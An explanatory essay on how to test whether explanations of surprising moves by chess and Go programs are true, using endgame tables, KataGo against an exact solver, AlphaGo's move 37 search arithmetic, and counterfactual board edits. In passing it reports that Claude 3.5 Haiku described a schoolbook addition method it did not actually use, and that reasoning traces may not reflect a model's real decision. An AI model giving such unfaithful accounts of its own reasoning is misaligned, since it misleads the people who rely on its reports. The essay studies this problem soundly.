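# How to check whether a model's explanation of a surprising decision is true

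## What an explanation of a move claims, and what can prove it true

Computer programs play chess and Go (a board game in which two players surround territory with stones) far better than any person, and they sometimes choose moves that strong players did not expect. The best-known example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. There are usually many explanations for such a move. They may come from a commentator, a second program or, now that language models can play, the program that made the move.

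In most fields, nobody can check a model's explanation of its decision. If a program turns down a loan application and gives a reason, there may be no independent way to find out whether the decision was right, let alone whether the reason influenced it. Explanations are easier to check in games. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, chose chess because the whole position is visible, a short program can list every legal move, and an engine can grade a move without reading any explanation of it. Even in chess, there are two separate things to check: whether the stated reason is true of the game, and whether that reason produced the choice.

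### Engines, networks without search, and language models

An engine is a program that plays a game and scores positions. It combines an evaluator, which turns a position into a number, with a search, which tries continuations and applies the evaluator to the positions they lead to. In chess the number is usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and converts into an expected win rate. The engine also outputs a principal variation, the sequence of best moves for both sides. Stockfish, one of the two leading chess engines, searches by minimax. It works backwards from the ends of the lines it has examined, choosing each side's best move at every step, and skips branches that cannot change the result.

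The other leading chess engine, Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), and the Go engine KataGo follow the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. A neural network takes in the position and produces a policy, a probability for each legal move before any search, and a value, an estimate of the expected result. A Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of continuations, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and descends the tree, choosing at each branching the move with the highest sum Q + U. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) describes Q as the average value of the positions below that move so far, and U as an exploration bonus that depends on the move's policy probability and its visit count. A move with a high policy probability therefore gets early visits. The bonus shrinks as the visits add up, and the search then returns to the move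 only if its values are good. The engine finally plays the move that came out best, usually the one with the most visits.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela learns its policy and value. Leela plays against itself, and training pushes the policy towards the visit counts from its searches in those games and the value towards the games' final results. The policy therefore reflects the conclusions of earlier searches but doesn't record the analysis behind them. When it favours a move before any search, there may be no line of analysis to cite as the reason.

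Some networks choose a move with little or no search, either in a single pass through the network or by scoring each legal move once. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) presents one from Google DeepMind that reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that the same network was rated only 2299 in a tournament against engines, and they prefer "master" to "grandmaster" for networks of this type.

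None of these programs explains its moves in words. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call engines "silent experts" and contrast them with language models, which write fluent explanations but play much worse. On a scale where the median grandmaster is rated 2730, they put Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071. Their own model, QUEEN, reaches 2697 by feeding the internal activity of a Leela network into a small language model. Stockfish and Leela are far stronger than all of these. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives them 3652 and 3444 on a computer rating list, though that scale is not directly comparable. An explanation of a move by one of these engines therefore has to come from someone or something else.

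### Two claims in one sentence

Suppose a program moves its rook from a1 to e1 and explains, "I moved the rook to stop the knight reaching e5." Black's knight is on d7, one jump from e5. The e-file is open, and no other black piece defends e5. The explanation makes a claim about the game, that the knight could have settled on e5 but now can't because the rook would take it. It also makes a claim about the cause, that the program chose the move for this reason.

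Either claim can be true while the other is false. In the original position, the program might have played the same move even without the knight, because its policy strongly favours rooks on open files. The claim about the game would then be true and the claim about the cause false. If there were a white bishop on g4 and the black king were on c8, the bishop would pin the knight so that it could not legally move. There would be no immediate threat to stop, and the claim about the game would be false. A language model that had lost track of the bishop might still have played the rook move because of the knight. The claim about the cause would then be true, even though the decision rested on a mistake.

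The claim about the game has three parts. The rules determine whether the knight can jump to e5. Checking whether it would survive there takes a move or two of calculation. Whether stopping it was worth a turn, when White could have done something else, depends on the value of the whole position. Explanations of surprising moves tend to rely on this third part.

Both mismatches occur in real systems. Haque and colleagues show an endgame in which the pawn move d4 wins and the king move Kb3 only draws. Leela's policy slightly favoured d4 (0.356 against 0.348), but its value was higher for Kb3 (0.146 against 0.105), and the search chose Kb3 at every budget up to 1,600 simulations. Anyone who said "Leela played Kb3 because it scored the resulting position higher" would have had the cause roughly right, and anyone who concluded that Kb3 was the better move would have been wrong. (From 2,700 simulations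 on, with the tree deep enough to confirm the win, the engine plays d4.)

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a case of the opposite mismatch in arithmetic. Researchers traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it combines something like a lookup table ("a number near 36 plus a number near 60") with features that calculate. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method gives the correct answer, 95, but the model did not use it.

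Who explains the move matters a great deal for the claim about its cause but hardly at all for the claim about the game. A human commentator may be right about the knight but can only guess at what happened inside the program. A second program can report whatever data its designers pass to it, such as visit counts, but it too is guessing about the rest. When the model that made the move explains it, the same network produces both the move and the text, but that does not let the model observe its own workings, as the addition example shows.

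QUEEN falls somewhere between the last two cases. Bhaskar and colleagues recognised that the model might learn to reproduce Leela's preferred move and then attach a reason to it. They tested for this on 1,000 positions in which at least five moves came within three percentage points of the best expected win rate, and QUEEN's move differed from Leela's in 53.8% of them. This is decent evidence that QUEEN does not simply copy Leela's policy, but not that the written reasons produced the move, because a model can depart from Leela and still rationalise its own choice.

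### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the standard terms. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process that produced the decision. The paper's example of a plausible explanation that may not be faithful comes from a text generator that developers add to a model and train on explanations written by people. Training rewards the generator for resembling what people write, without reference to how the model reached its decision, so its text is convincing but has no guarantee of being faithful. Such explanations are easy to produce in chess, because stock comments about putting rooks on open files or knights on strong central squares fit most sensible moves.

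Jacovi and Goldberg reject three ways of checking whether an explanation is faithful to how the model works. Human judgement measures only plausibility, because judges who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Comparison with the "right" explanation fails because a model's wrong decisions have causes too, and a faithful explanation of a blunder should not look like an explanation of a good move. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. They also think that no explanation of a complicated model will be perfectly faithful, since it always leaves something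 out, so they would rather researchers measured degrees of faithfulness.

Barez and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly, requiring the chain of reasoning to be sound as well. For games, a definition without that requirement is more useful, because an honest account of a bad move can then count as faithful. But their test of whether a stated reason matters also works well for games. They replace an assertion in the reasoning with its negation, and if the answer stays the same, it did not depend on that assertion.

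Bhaskar and colleagues measure the accuracy of explanations by playing strength, substantiation by whether the principal variation contains mistakes (QUEEN's had none in 66.6% of ordinary positions), and coherence by having GPT-5.6-Sol grade the prose. Sol gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts and gave itself 3.61. Even allowing for bias in Sol's grading of itself, QUEEN seems to describe positions less reliably than Sol despite being a much stronger player, and Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN invents motifs. These are reasonable measures of the writing and of the claim about the game, but none of them would change if QUEEN had made up every reason after settling on the move. Parfenova likewise treats plausibility, consistency with the chosen move and correctness as distinct properties.

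### Ground truth for claims about the game

Ground truth is an independent fact used to check a claim. For claims about the game, the strongest kind is an exact solution. Chess has endgame tables, which list the result of perfect play for every position with few enough pieces. Programmers build them backwards from checkmate. They mark the positions where one side is already mated, then the positions that lead there by force, and so on until there are none left to mark. According to *Op1*, a 2025 announcement from the free chess site Lichess, complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, and a new partial set for eight covers about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in practice. A full eight-piece set is "not on the horizon" because it would have to cover about 38 quadrillion positions.

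In the ninth game of their 1984 world championship match, Karpov and Kasparov reached an ending in which Black could retreat the bishop into the corner with 66...Bh1. According to Lichess, about thirty years passed before anyone could convincingly conclude that this was the only move to draw. A lookup in the endgame table now confirms it. The lookup doesn't show why the other moves lose, so it can verify "this was the only move that drew", but checking "because the bishop needed the long diagonal" requires further analysis.

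With more pieces on the board, the best available judge is a strong engine. Bhaskar and colleagues write that a modern engine's evaluations can be treated as an oracle, given enough search, and most research on chess explanations does this. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) cautions that engines produce strong moves, but in most positions with no absolute guarantee. In small chess endings, the gap between engine play and perfect play is tiny. Haque and colleagues ran Leela on 4.73 million positions with a king and a pawn on each side, and counted a mistake whenever its move turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The policy alone made 20,884 mistakes. With 400 simulations per move, Leela made 423, or about one in 11,000 positions.

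Expert opinion comes last. It covers every position and, unlike tables and engines, gives reasons in words, but 66...Bh1 suggests that many experts can go thirty years without settling a question. Before using engines in place of exact solutions, it helps to know how badly a superhuman engine can go wrong.

### KataGo against an exact solver

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) measured this in Go. There is no exact solver for Go in general, but there is one for endgames in which secure stones have already divided the board into separate small battles. The solver analyses each battle separately, calculates how much a move there improves the position (its "incentive"), and picks the move with the largest incentive. If the incentives do not determine the best move, it runs a full search. It can handle solutions more than 60 moves long.

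The test set began with 22 problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's *Mathematical Go*, a mathematics book on Go endgames. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Husna and Müller added modified versions with cleaner borders between the battles, positions from games the solver had played out perfectly, and positions from simplified versions of problem C.11. They counted a move as correct if it was among the solver's optimal moves, and averaged the results over five runs. The figures below are for the stronger of two KataGo networks.

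| Test set | Positions | Correct, policy alone | Correct, search with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified C.11 | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

They also had KataGo play matches against the solver. Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, gives the counts: from 120 won starting positions in the perfect-games set, KataGo kept the win in 109, or 90.8%, and the solver kept it in all 120. (Husna puts the search at 100 visits per move and the later paper puts it at 500, so it is not quite clear how strong a KataGo this was.)

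More search helped only up to a point. As Husna and Müller doubled the budget ten times, to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell back. In the original problem C.3, KataGo never found the only winning move, K1. At different budgets it chose three other moves, all losing, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further search went into one of them, F11. Its estimated win rate for every move, including K1, stayed below 40%. In the modified C.11, it found a winning move with a moderate search but switched to a losing one with a deeper search. Its estimated win rates for the losing moves were high throughout.

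If a commentator had written "K1 wins" about problem C.3, a researcher using KataGo to check the explanation would have marked this true statement as false. Running the engine for longer would have made the researcher more confident in the wrong verdict.

In the simplified C.11 positions where one move had a better incentive than all others, KataGo with 100 visits always chose a winning move, but chose the one with the best incentive only 73.8% of the time. Husna and Müller take this to mean that it finds a win without learning the small differences in what moves are worth. So the explanation "I played here because it was the biggest move on the board" would have been false for about a quarter of these moves, even though all of them were winning.

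The table's error rate of one in four does not apply to KataGo's verdicts in general. The original problems are unusually hard, with one or two winning moves and half a point at stake, and many of the errors involve long corridors of nearly equal value. In most games, an error that small would go unnoticed. But KataGo also has weaknesses outside composed puzzles. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers searched for a strategy to exploit KataGo's weaknesses and found one that beat it in 97% of games. An engine much stronger than any person can still be wrong, and the error may not be visible in its own numbers.

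### Ground truth for claims about the cause

All of this concerns the game. An endgame table can prove that a rook move was the only one that saved the draw, but the program may have chosen it from a general tendency to put rooks on open files. Evidence of why the program chose the move has to come from the program itself.

The most direct evidence is the record of the program's search, if there is one. The search tree shows which continuations the program examined, how many visits each received and what values the search returned. If someone explains that the program declined a capture because of a particular reply, the tree shows whether the search ever reached that reply and whether the value of the capture dropped when it did. The tree doesn't show why the network produced its numbers, and a network that plays without search leaves no tree. A language model may write a reasoning trace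 before its answer. The trace resembles a record of the decision, but it is more output from the same model and also needs checking.

If no record exists, or the record stops too early, researchers can intervene. They can take the knight off d7 and see whether the program still moves its rook to e1. They can also replace part of the network's activity with activity from another position, a technique called activation patching. Barez and colleagues recommend it for grounding explanations in what a model computes. An intervention gives evidence of cause and effect, but it is easy to change more than one thing. Removing the knight also leaves Black a piece down, and the program might change its move for that reason alone.

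In the remaining approach, researchers train a model to follow a rule they chose and then ask it why it decided as it did. If the model has really learned the rule, they know the cause of its decision without having to infer it. But because the model was built for the test, the result is evidence about how well such models can report their own reasons, and only by analogy about why some other program played its surprising move.

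## Reading the search record: the case of AlphaGo's move 37

AlphaGo recorded its search as it played. After the second game against Lee Sedol, David Silver, who led the team that built AlphaGo, checked the record to find out about move 37. He found one number, a probability of one in ten thousand, and most retellings of the story rely on it. What the number can explain depends on how the search used it.

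### How AlphaGo searched

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. It had three learned parts. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict strong human players' moves, using about 30 million positions from an internet Go server, and it was right 57% of the time. The value network learned from games AlphaGo played against itself. The rollout policy also predicted human moves. It was right only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move instead of the policy network's 3 milliseconds, so AlphaGo could use it to play games out to the end.

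Each simulation in AlphaGo's search has four steps:

1. Selection. The program follows the highest-scoring moves until it runs out of tree.
2. Expansion. Once the program has followed a move often enough (about 40 times in the Fan Hui match), it adds the position after that move to the tree. The policy network supplies a probability for each move available there.
3. Evaluation. The value network estimates the result from the last position reached, and the rollout policy plays the game out from there. The program gives the two results equal weight.
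4. Backup. The program goes back over the path, adds a visit to each move on it and updates each move's average result.

AlphaGo played the move its search had visited most, rather than the one with the best average value, because a few lucky visits can produce a good average. When these were different moves, the match version searched for longer.

The score in the first step is

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

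Q is the move's average result so far, from the point of view of the player making it. It runs from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so a difference of 0.02 in Q equals one percentage point of winning chance. Everything after the plus sign is the exploration bonus, which shrinks as the search visits the move and grows slowly as it visits other moves. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move, N is the number of visits to it, and "total visits" counts the visits to all the moves available in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and DeepMind used 5 for the Fan Hui match.

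### When the search tries an unlikely move

Suppose the search has made 10,000 visits from the current position. The favourite, a move with P = 0.3, has taken 9,000 of them. Another move has P = 0.0001 and no visits at all. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the bonuses are:

- for the unlikely move, 5 × 0.0001 × 100 / (1 + 0) = 0.05
- for the favourite, 5 × 0.3 × 100 / (1 + 9,000) ≈ 0.017

The unlikely move's P is 3,000 times smaller than the favourite's, but its bonus is now larger because visits to the favourite have reduced the favourite's bonus. Between these two, the search will pick the unlikely move if its Q is less than 0.033 below the favourite's, a gap of about 1.7 percentage points in winning chance.

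But an unvisited move has no results to average, so the program has to give it a starting Q. Silver and colleagues write that new moves start with zero visits and a zero total, but they don't say what Q the program uses before the first visit. That starting value matters a great deal. In the table below, the favourite has a Q of 0.2 (a 60% chance of winning) and keeps taking 90% of the visits.

| Starting Q of the unlikely move | What it amounts to | Total visits before the search first tries it |
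|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | as good as the favourite | about 3,300 |
| 0 | an even game | about 167,000 |
| −1 | a certain loss | about 5.8 million |

These figures ignore the other moves, which would also use up visits. AlphaGo examined roughly 60,000 positions a second, so the wait would be negligible in the first case, about three seconds in the second and about a minute and a half in the third. The truth of the claim that "the program considered this move and rejected it" can therefore depend on a setting that few explanations would mention.

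After its first visit, the unlikely move must have a higher Q for each further visit. In the earlier position with 10,000 visits, one visit gives the move a real Q and halves its bonus to 0.025. To get a second visit, its Q can be at most 0.008 below the favourite's. After two visits, the bonuses are about equal, so its Q must be about as high as the favourite's. After ten, its Q must be about 0.012 higher.

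The unlikely move also has to overtake the favourite's 9,000 visits before AlphaGo will play it. If the favourite gets no more visits while this happens, its bonus rises to about 0.023 because the total number of visits keeps growing. The unlikely move therefore has to stay about 0.023 ahead on Q, a little over one percentage point of winning chance, for thousands of simulations. The search uses those simulations to look for the opponent's best replies, so a high Q that depended on a weak reply will not last. The unlikely move could also gain the lead it needs if the favourite's Q falls as the search goes deeper.

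In this example, the low P delays the move but does not stop it, and the lead in value it needs is small.

### The first explanations of move 37

Move 37 came about an hour into the game, on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge. Players normally make it one line lower, because an opponent pushed along the fourth line gains a lot of territory.

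*The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a press report from the match, records the first reactions. One commentator called it "a very strange move" and the other said, "I thought it was a mistake." Lee left the room for a while and took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, by then an adviser to the AlphaGo team, said he had never seen a human play this move and called it "so beautiful". Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, quotes Lee saying that he had thought AlphaGo was based on probability calculation until he saw this move, and that AlphaGo was surely creative.

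The commentators compared the move with how people play, which doesn't explain why AlphaGo chose it. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, offered an explanation on the day of the game. AlphaGo had played two unusual moves in the same area, 15 and 29, and Kierulf wrote that the shoulder hit made "the whole thing work" and that Black even ended up with ten points of territory there. We can check whether the shoulder hit had that effect in the game. For the effect to explain AlphaGo's choice, AlphaGo must have played the earlier moves to prepare for the shoulder hit, or at least have chosen the shoulder hit to rescue them. AlphaGo keeps the relevant part of its search tree from one turn to the next, but it chooses each move afresh and doesn't store plans separately. If the principal variation at move 29 already contained the shoulder hit, that would be good evidence that the earlier moves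 were preparation for it. DeepMind does not appear to have published that variation.

### What one in ten thousand means

According to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37*, David Silver had no more insight than anyone else during the game. Afterwards he went back to the control room to look at the calculations and found that AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play the move. He said AlphaGo uses such probabilities to guide the moves it considers.

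The one-in-ten-thousand figure is the policy network's estimate, not a count of how often people play such moves, which nobody has. The board had about 325 empty points, so an even spread would have given each a probability of about one in 325. The network gave this move a probability roughly thirty times lower. According to the press report, the machine calculated what a professional would do, but the published version of the network learned from players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the server, not specifically from professionals. Silver and colleagues report how often the network's first choice was right, but not how well it estimates the probability of very rare moves. I would be surprised if the true figure were near one in ten, but not if it were one in two thousand.

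The one-in-ten-thousand figure may not be the P that the search used. The Fan Hui version adjusted the probabilities with a "temperature" setting of 0.67 before storing them. Depending on how the program applied this setting, one in ten thousand would become roughly one in a million or one in five hundred. The press report does not say which figure Silver read.

The report's own explanation is that "the machine knew the move wouldn't make sense" to people and played it anyway. The first half loosely describes a low P. The second half is misleading if it suggests that the expected surprise influenced the choice. A low P can only lower a move's score in the selection rule, so the reason AlphaGo played the move has to be in Q.

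Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reached the same conclusion from the published paper and took it further. Bailey argued that the move "must have had a very high action value" to overcome its low P, and that this value must have come from the value network, since the rollout policy had learned only from human games. The first claim overstates what the rule requires, because the worked example shows that a small lead is enough if it lasts.

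The second step is plausible but doesn't follow. The rollouts begin after the shoulder hit is on the board, so a policy that would never choose the move can still win games from the resulting position. In DeepMind's tests of the 2015 version, AlphaGo without the value network was also stronger (rated 2416) than AlphaGo without rollouts (2177). The full program was rated 2890. The value network had improved by the Lee match, which helps Bailey's case, but these ratings are averages over many games and don't show what happened at one move.

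Bailey also asked whether the search might never have tried the move at all. Under the published rule, the bonus of an unvisited move keeps growing, so the search would eventually try it, but AlphaGo might not have had enough time. Searching the same position again may also produce a different tree, because the rollouts are random, the program randomly rotates or reflects the board before each network evaluation, and many simulations run at once. Even someone who had AlphaGo's networks today could therefore find out only what it tends to do in that position, and would need the original log to see what it did during the game.

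### What DeepMind made public

DeepMind has shown what a fuller record looks like. For one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues published the value network's estimate for the leading moves, the tree's averages from the value network alone and from rollouts alone, the policy probabilities, the share of simulations that each move received, and the principal variation. The program stores the value-network and rollout totals separately, so the same figures for move 37 would have answered Bailey's question directly. (The published example also includes a useful warning about principal variations. Fan Hui did not play the reply that AlphaGo's search expected, though he said afterwards that he preferred it.)

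For move 37, the public got the one-in-ten-thousand figure and some of AlphaGo's assessments of the game as a whole. The American Go E-Journal reported that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said AlphaGo was confident of winning from about the midpoint, when professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. In September 2016, DeepMind published commentaries on all five games by Fan Hui with the professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, says that they included AlphaGo's real-time assessments. These are useful, but a win rate for the position is only one number at the top of the search tree. DeepMind does not appear to have released the rest of the tree, including the visits and values for move 37 and its alternatives.

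So the evidence supports this explanation: the policy network gave the move a very low probability, the search explored it anyway, and its estimated value stayed high enough for it to get the most visits. The claim about value and visits is inferred from the published rule, but the inference is fairly safe. No public record shows which alternatives came close, how long the search took to find the move, or which continuations made it look good.

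### The same move in KataGo

In 2016, nobody could check AlphaGo's evaluation of move 37 against a stronger player's. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay on the match, argues that the move did not win the game, citing expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. It adds that AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed AlphaGo steadily ahead, and raises the question of who other than AlphaGo could settle the matter.

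KataGo can now do this, more or less. It is free, so anyone can load the game and repeat the analysis. It is very strong, though not unbeatable. In *go lives*, Lantz describes a 2026 exhibition in which the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo, given a two-stone handicap (worth roughly an extra move at the start), beat it in two games out of three. The half-point endgame errors that Husna and Müller found matter less here, since move 37 came early and involved no exact counting.

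AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a KataGo review of the game, found that KataGo would have made one other exchange first (a move and the opponent's answer to it) and then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo's main developer has since added that a recent KataGo network puts about 25% of its policy on the move before any search, and that the evaluation hardly changes over that move and the next two or three. According to the developer, Black had other moves that were about as good, and Lee's reply was fine.

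The flat evaluation is weaker evidence than it may seem. An engine's evaluation already assumes good play from both sides, so even a brilliant move should leave it roughly unchanged unless the engine had overlooked that move. The stronger evidence against the popular story is that other moves were about as good. According to KataGo's analysis, move 37 was very good, but AlphaGo didn't need to find it and the game did not depend on it. The move could still have been as surprising as its reputation suggests, but this analysis doesn't support calling it the move that won the game.

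KataGo's 25% is 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure. The two numbers measure different things, because AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict human moves and KataGo's learned from its own searches. A move can therefore be very unlikely from a human and still be an obvious candidate for KataGo. But both numbers are used the same way in the search, where the difference matters a great deal. Under AlphaGo's rule, after only 100 visits, P = 0.25 would give an unvisited move a bonus of 12.5, on a scale where Q can never exceed 1, so the search would try it almost immediately. With P = 0.0001, the bonus would be 0.005.

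AlphaGo probably played the shoulder hit because its search found merit in a move that its policy had almost ruled out. The same explanation would be false for a recent KataGo, whose policy proposes the move straight away, leaving the search only to confirm it. Saying that the program played the move because its policy favours such moves would be reasonable for KataGo but wrong for AlphaGo. KataGo's analysis is therefore good evidence of whether the shoulder hit was a strong move, but poor evidence of why AlphaGo played it. It is a mistake to run a modern engine on an old game and report the engine's reasons as the original player's.

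### People reading the tree

A raw search tree is too large to read. Lam, Lin and colleagues built an interface to find out whether people could learn anything from one (*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, 2021). Their program plays Tug of War, a strategy game they made with the StarCraft 2 engine. Players buy buildings in two lanes, the buildings produce soldiers every 30 seconds, and the soldiers march on the enemy's bases. Before each wave, the program uses minimax to search two waves ahead. It considers 20 of its own options and 10 of the opponent's for the first wave, then 5 and 3 for the second, for a total of up to 3,000 possible futures per decision.

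This program has to predict the next state with a learned network, whereas a Go program gets the next position from the rules. A second network estimates the chance of winning from the predicted states. The interface first shows the line of play the program expects, with each predicted state drawn as a small picture, and the user can then open the alternatives.

Three of the system's developers and two of its designers spent about four hours looking for flaws. They started with 13 games that the program had lost, and went to the decisions just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply, or where the estimates varied a lot between options. They found several kinds of error:

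- The program predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules make impossible.
- It predicted enemy soldiers of a type that the enemy had no building to produce.
- Two options that left the bottom lane alone led to different predictions for that lane.
- In one line, the program's base had been destroyed, but the search carried on past the end of the game and gave the program some chance of winning.
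- Two nearly identical futures had very different evaluations. In one, the program expected to win by destroying the top base, and in the other by destroying the bottom one.

A script then searched for the first error. In 4 of 6 lost games, the program predicted shortly before losing that a base would recover, sometimes by more than 10% of its health.

This result supports tree reading, because people could use the rules of Tug of War to check a single step of the program's calculation. They could see that a base cannot heal without being better at the game than the program. The result is weaker evidence about why the program lost. Lam and colleagues looked only at lost games, and they did not correct the faulty predictions and rerun the search to see whether the program would have chosen differently. An impossible state may have had no effect if it was in a branch that was going to lose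 anyway. The five people had also built the system, so the study provides little evidence about what an outsider would find in four hours.

Most of these errors could not happen in chess or Go, where the program has the exact rules, but the last one could. A reader of the tree can see that two similar positions have suspiciously different values, but not why the program assigned them.

### A language model reading the tree

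In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Llama 3.3, to read the search record. A user asks a question in ordinary English, such as "Why did the agent choose Up at the current state?" The model identifies the state and action in question, a separate step checks whether the recorded tree has enough information to answer, and the model writes an answer from the visit counts, values and risk figures. Lu and colleagues wanted to avoid the logical templates that experts had to write for each new problem in earlier systems.

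They tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent tries to reach a goal without falling into holes, and often slides in a direction it didn't choose. There were 21 questions. The model identified the right state in 20 of them but the right action in only 15. The check for sufficient information was right every time, though it relied on hand-written rules and a person, not on the language model. In the final answers, the model correctly stated what the agent had done in 15 cases and mentioned the risks in 19. (The paper's table has 16 for the agent's action, and 15 for answers that passed every check.)

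Naming the action the agent took is about the easiest part of explaining it, and the log records it, so an error rate above 25% is not encouraging. The test was also lenient, since Lu and colleagues checked only whether the answer mentioned the key facts, and they describe the test as an initial check.

Lu and colleagues' own sample answer shows what a keyword check can miss. To explain why the agent went left, the answer gives left an average value of −0.733 over 363 visits, against −0.789 for down and −0.761 for right, which is a sensible reason for the choice. It then gives high risk as the reason for rejecting down, but puts that risk at 34.1% and, a few lines later, at 78.4%. The risk of left is 58.4%, so if the first figure for down were correct, down would have been the safer move and the stated reason would be false. The answer also leaves out the fourth direction, although it claims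 that left had the highest value of all the possible actions. A better check would compare every number in the answer with the log, which is easy to automate, and would also test whether the search used that number. Lu and colleagues list risk among the evidence for explanations, but their account of the search doesn't make it a separate factor in the choice.

When the tree has too little information about an option, the system runs more simulations from that point before it answers. These help show whether the option was good, but they cannot have influenced the agent's decision because it had already moved. Suppose a Go program gave a move three visits and dropped it, and a later search of 50,000 visits finds a refutation. Even though the refutation is real, it would be false to say that the program avoided the move because of it. The program dropped the move because of three unpromising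 evaluations and a low P. An explanation system therefore needs to keep the original record separate from anything it adds, and to show which one each sentence relies on.

### Where the tree runs out

A tree can also mislead when the search has neglected an important move. The selection rule also applies to the opponent's moves, so a strong reply with a very low P may get few or no visits and barely affect the values above it. In the fourth game of the match, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, Lee played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo followed it with a mistake. Google's account gives no search figures, so it can't confirm that AlphaGo's search had neglected Lee's move, but the rule allows this kind of failure. A log would show the neglect as a small N next to the reply, which a reader who looked only at the principal variation would miss.

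A more basic limit is that the tree contains only values to explain other values. A reader can trace AlphaGo's preference for move 37 to the move's Q, and the high Q to the values of positions further down, but the branches end in only the value network's estimates and the results of the rollouts. This may be enough in a tactical position, where the branches soon reach something a person can recognise, such as a captured group of stones, or in an endgame where the search reaches the final score.

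Move 37 is a bad case for reading the search record. KataGo's developer says that there were no critical tactics around the move, and that the continuations and the shapes they produce are fairly obvious to a Go player. The hard part was judging whether those shapes would be good to have over the next 50 to 100 moves, which is further than any search can work through. The developer doubts that anyone can usefully put such a judgement into words. If that is right, a complete log of AlphaGo's search would show which continuations it compared and how their values differed, but most of what made the move surprising would still be inside the value network. Finding it would take experiments on the network itself, as it would for networks that look ahead without a search. Trees extracted from a language model's written reasoning are even less reliable, because the writing may not record how the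 model made its decision.

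## Changing the position to see whether the move changes

When the search record doesn't contain enough to check an explanation, anyone who can run the program can still try a counterfactual test. They change one thing in the position, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes as the explanation predicts.

### Turning a reason into a prediction

In the earlier example, the program moves its rook from a1 to e1 "to stop the knight reaching e5". The knight is on d7. Removing it would leave Black a piece down, so it is better to move it to another square. From b6 the knight can't reach e5 in one jump, but from c6 it still can. If the explanation is true, the program should stop favoring the rook move when the knight is on b6 but still favor it when the knight is on c6. The c6 version is a control edit, which changes the board about as much as the test edit but leaves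 the stated reason in place.

Checking only whether the move changes is a coarse test, because a program may keep a move whose value has fallen sharply or drop one that was barely ahead. The move's lead, which is the program's value for the rook move minus its value for the best alternative, is more informative. Suppose that, on a scale from −1 to 1, the lead is 0.06 in the original position, 0.05 with the knight on c6 and −0.03 with the knight on b6. Shifting the knight lowers the lead by 0.01, and losing the threat lowers it by a further 0.08. For a network that plays without search, policy probabilities can replace values.

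The same edits can test either claim, depending on which program evaluates the positions. If a strong engine rates the rook move lower when the knight is on b6, that supports the claim about the game. Testing the claim about the cause requires running the program that chose the move on the edited positions.

Control edits matter because a program's values can shift even when an edit should make no difference. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) gave Leela positions that must have the same value. For example, rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling makes no difference to the game. In 200,000 such positions, the largest difference between versions exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and 0.5 in 0.09%. When they swapped the two sides' set-ups in 400,000 positions from a game database, the difference exceeded 0.05 in only 0.4%.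 The 0.08 in the rook example could easily be noise on a strange board, but probably not in an ordinary middlegame. More search helps slowly, with eight times as much cutting the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

### The pawn on h6

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's choices, describes a move that suits this kind of test. White could develop the bishop to e3 straight away. AlphaZero instead plays 9.Bg5 to provoke Black into attacking the bishop with 9...h6, and only then retreats to e3. The net effect is that Black's pawn stands on h6 instead of h7.

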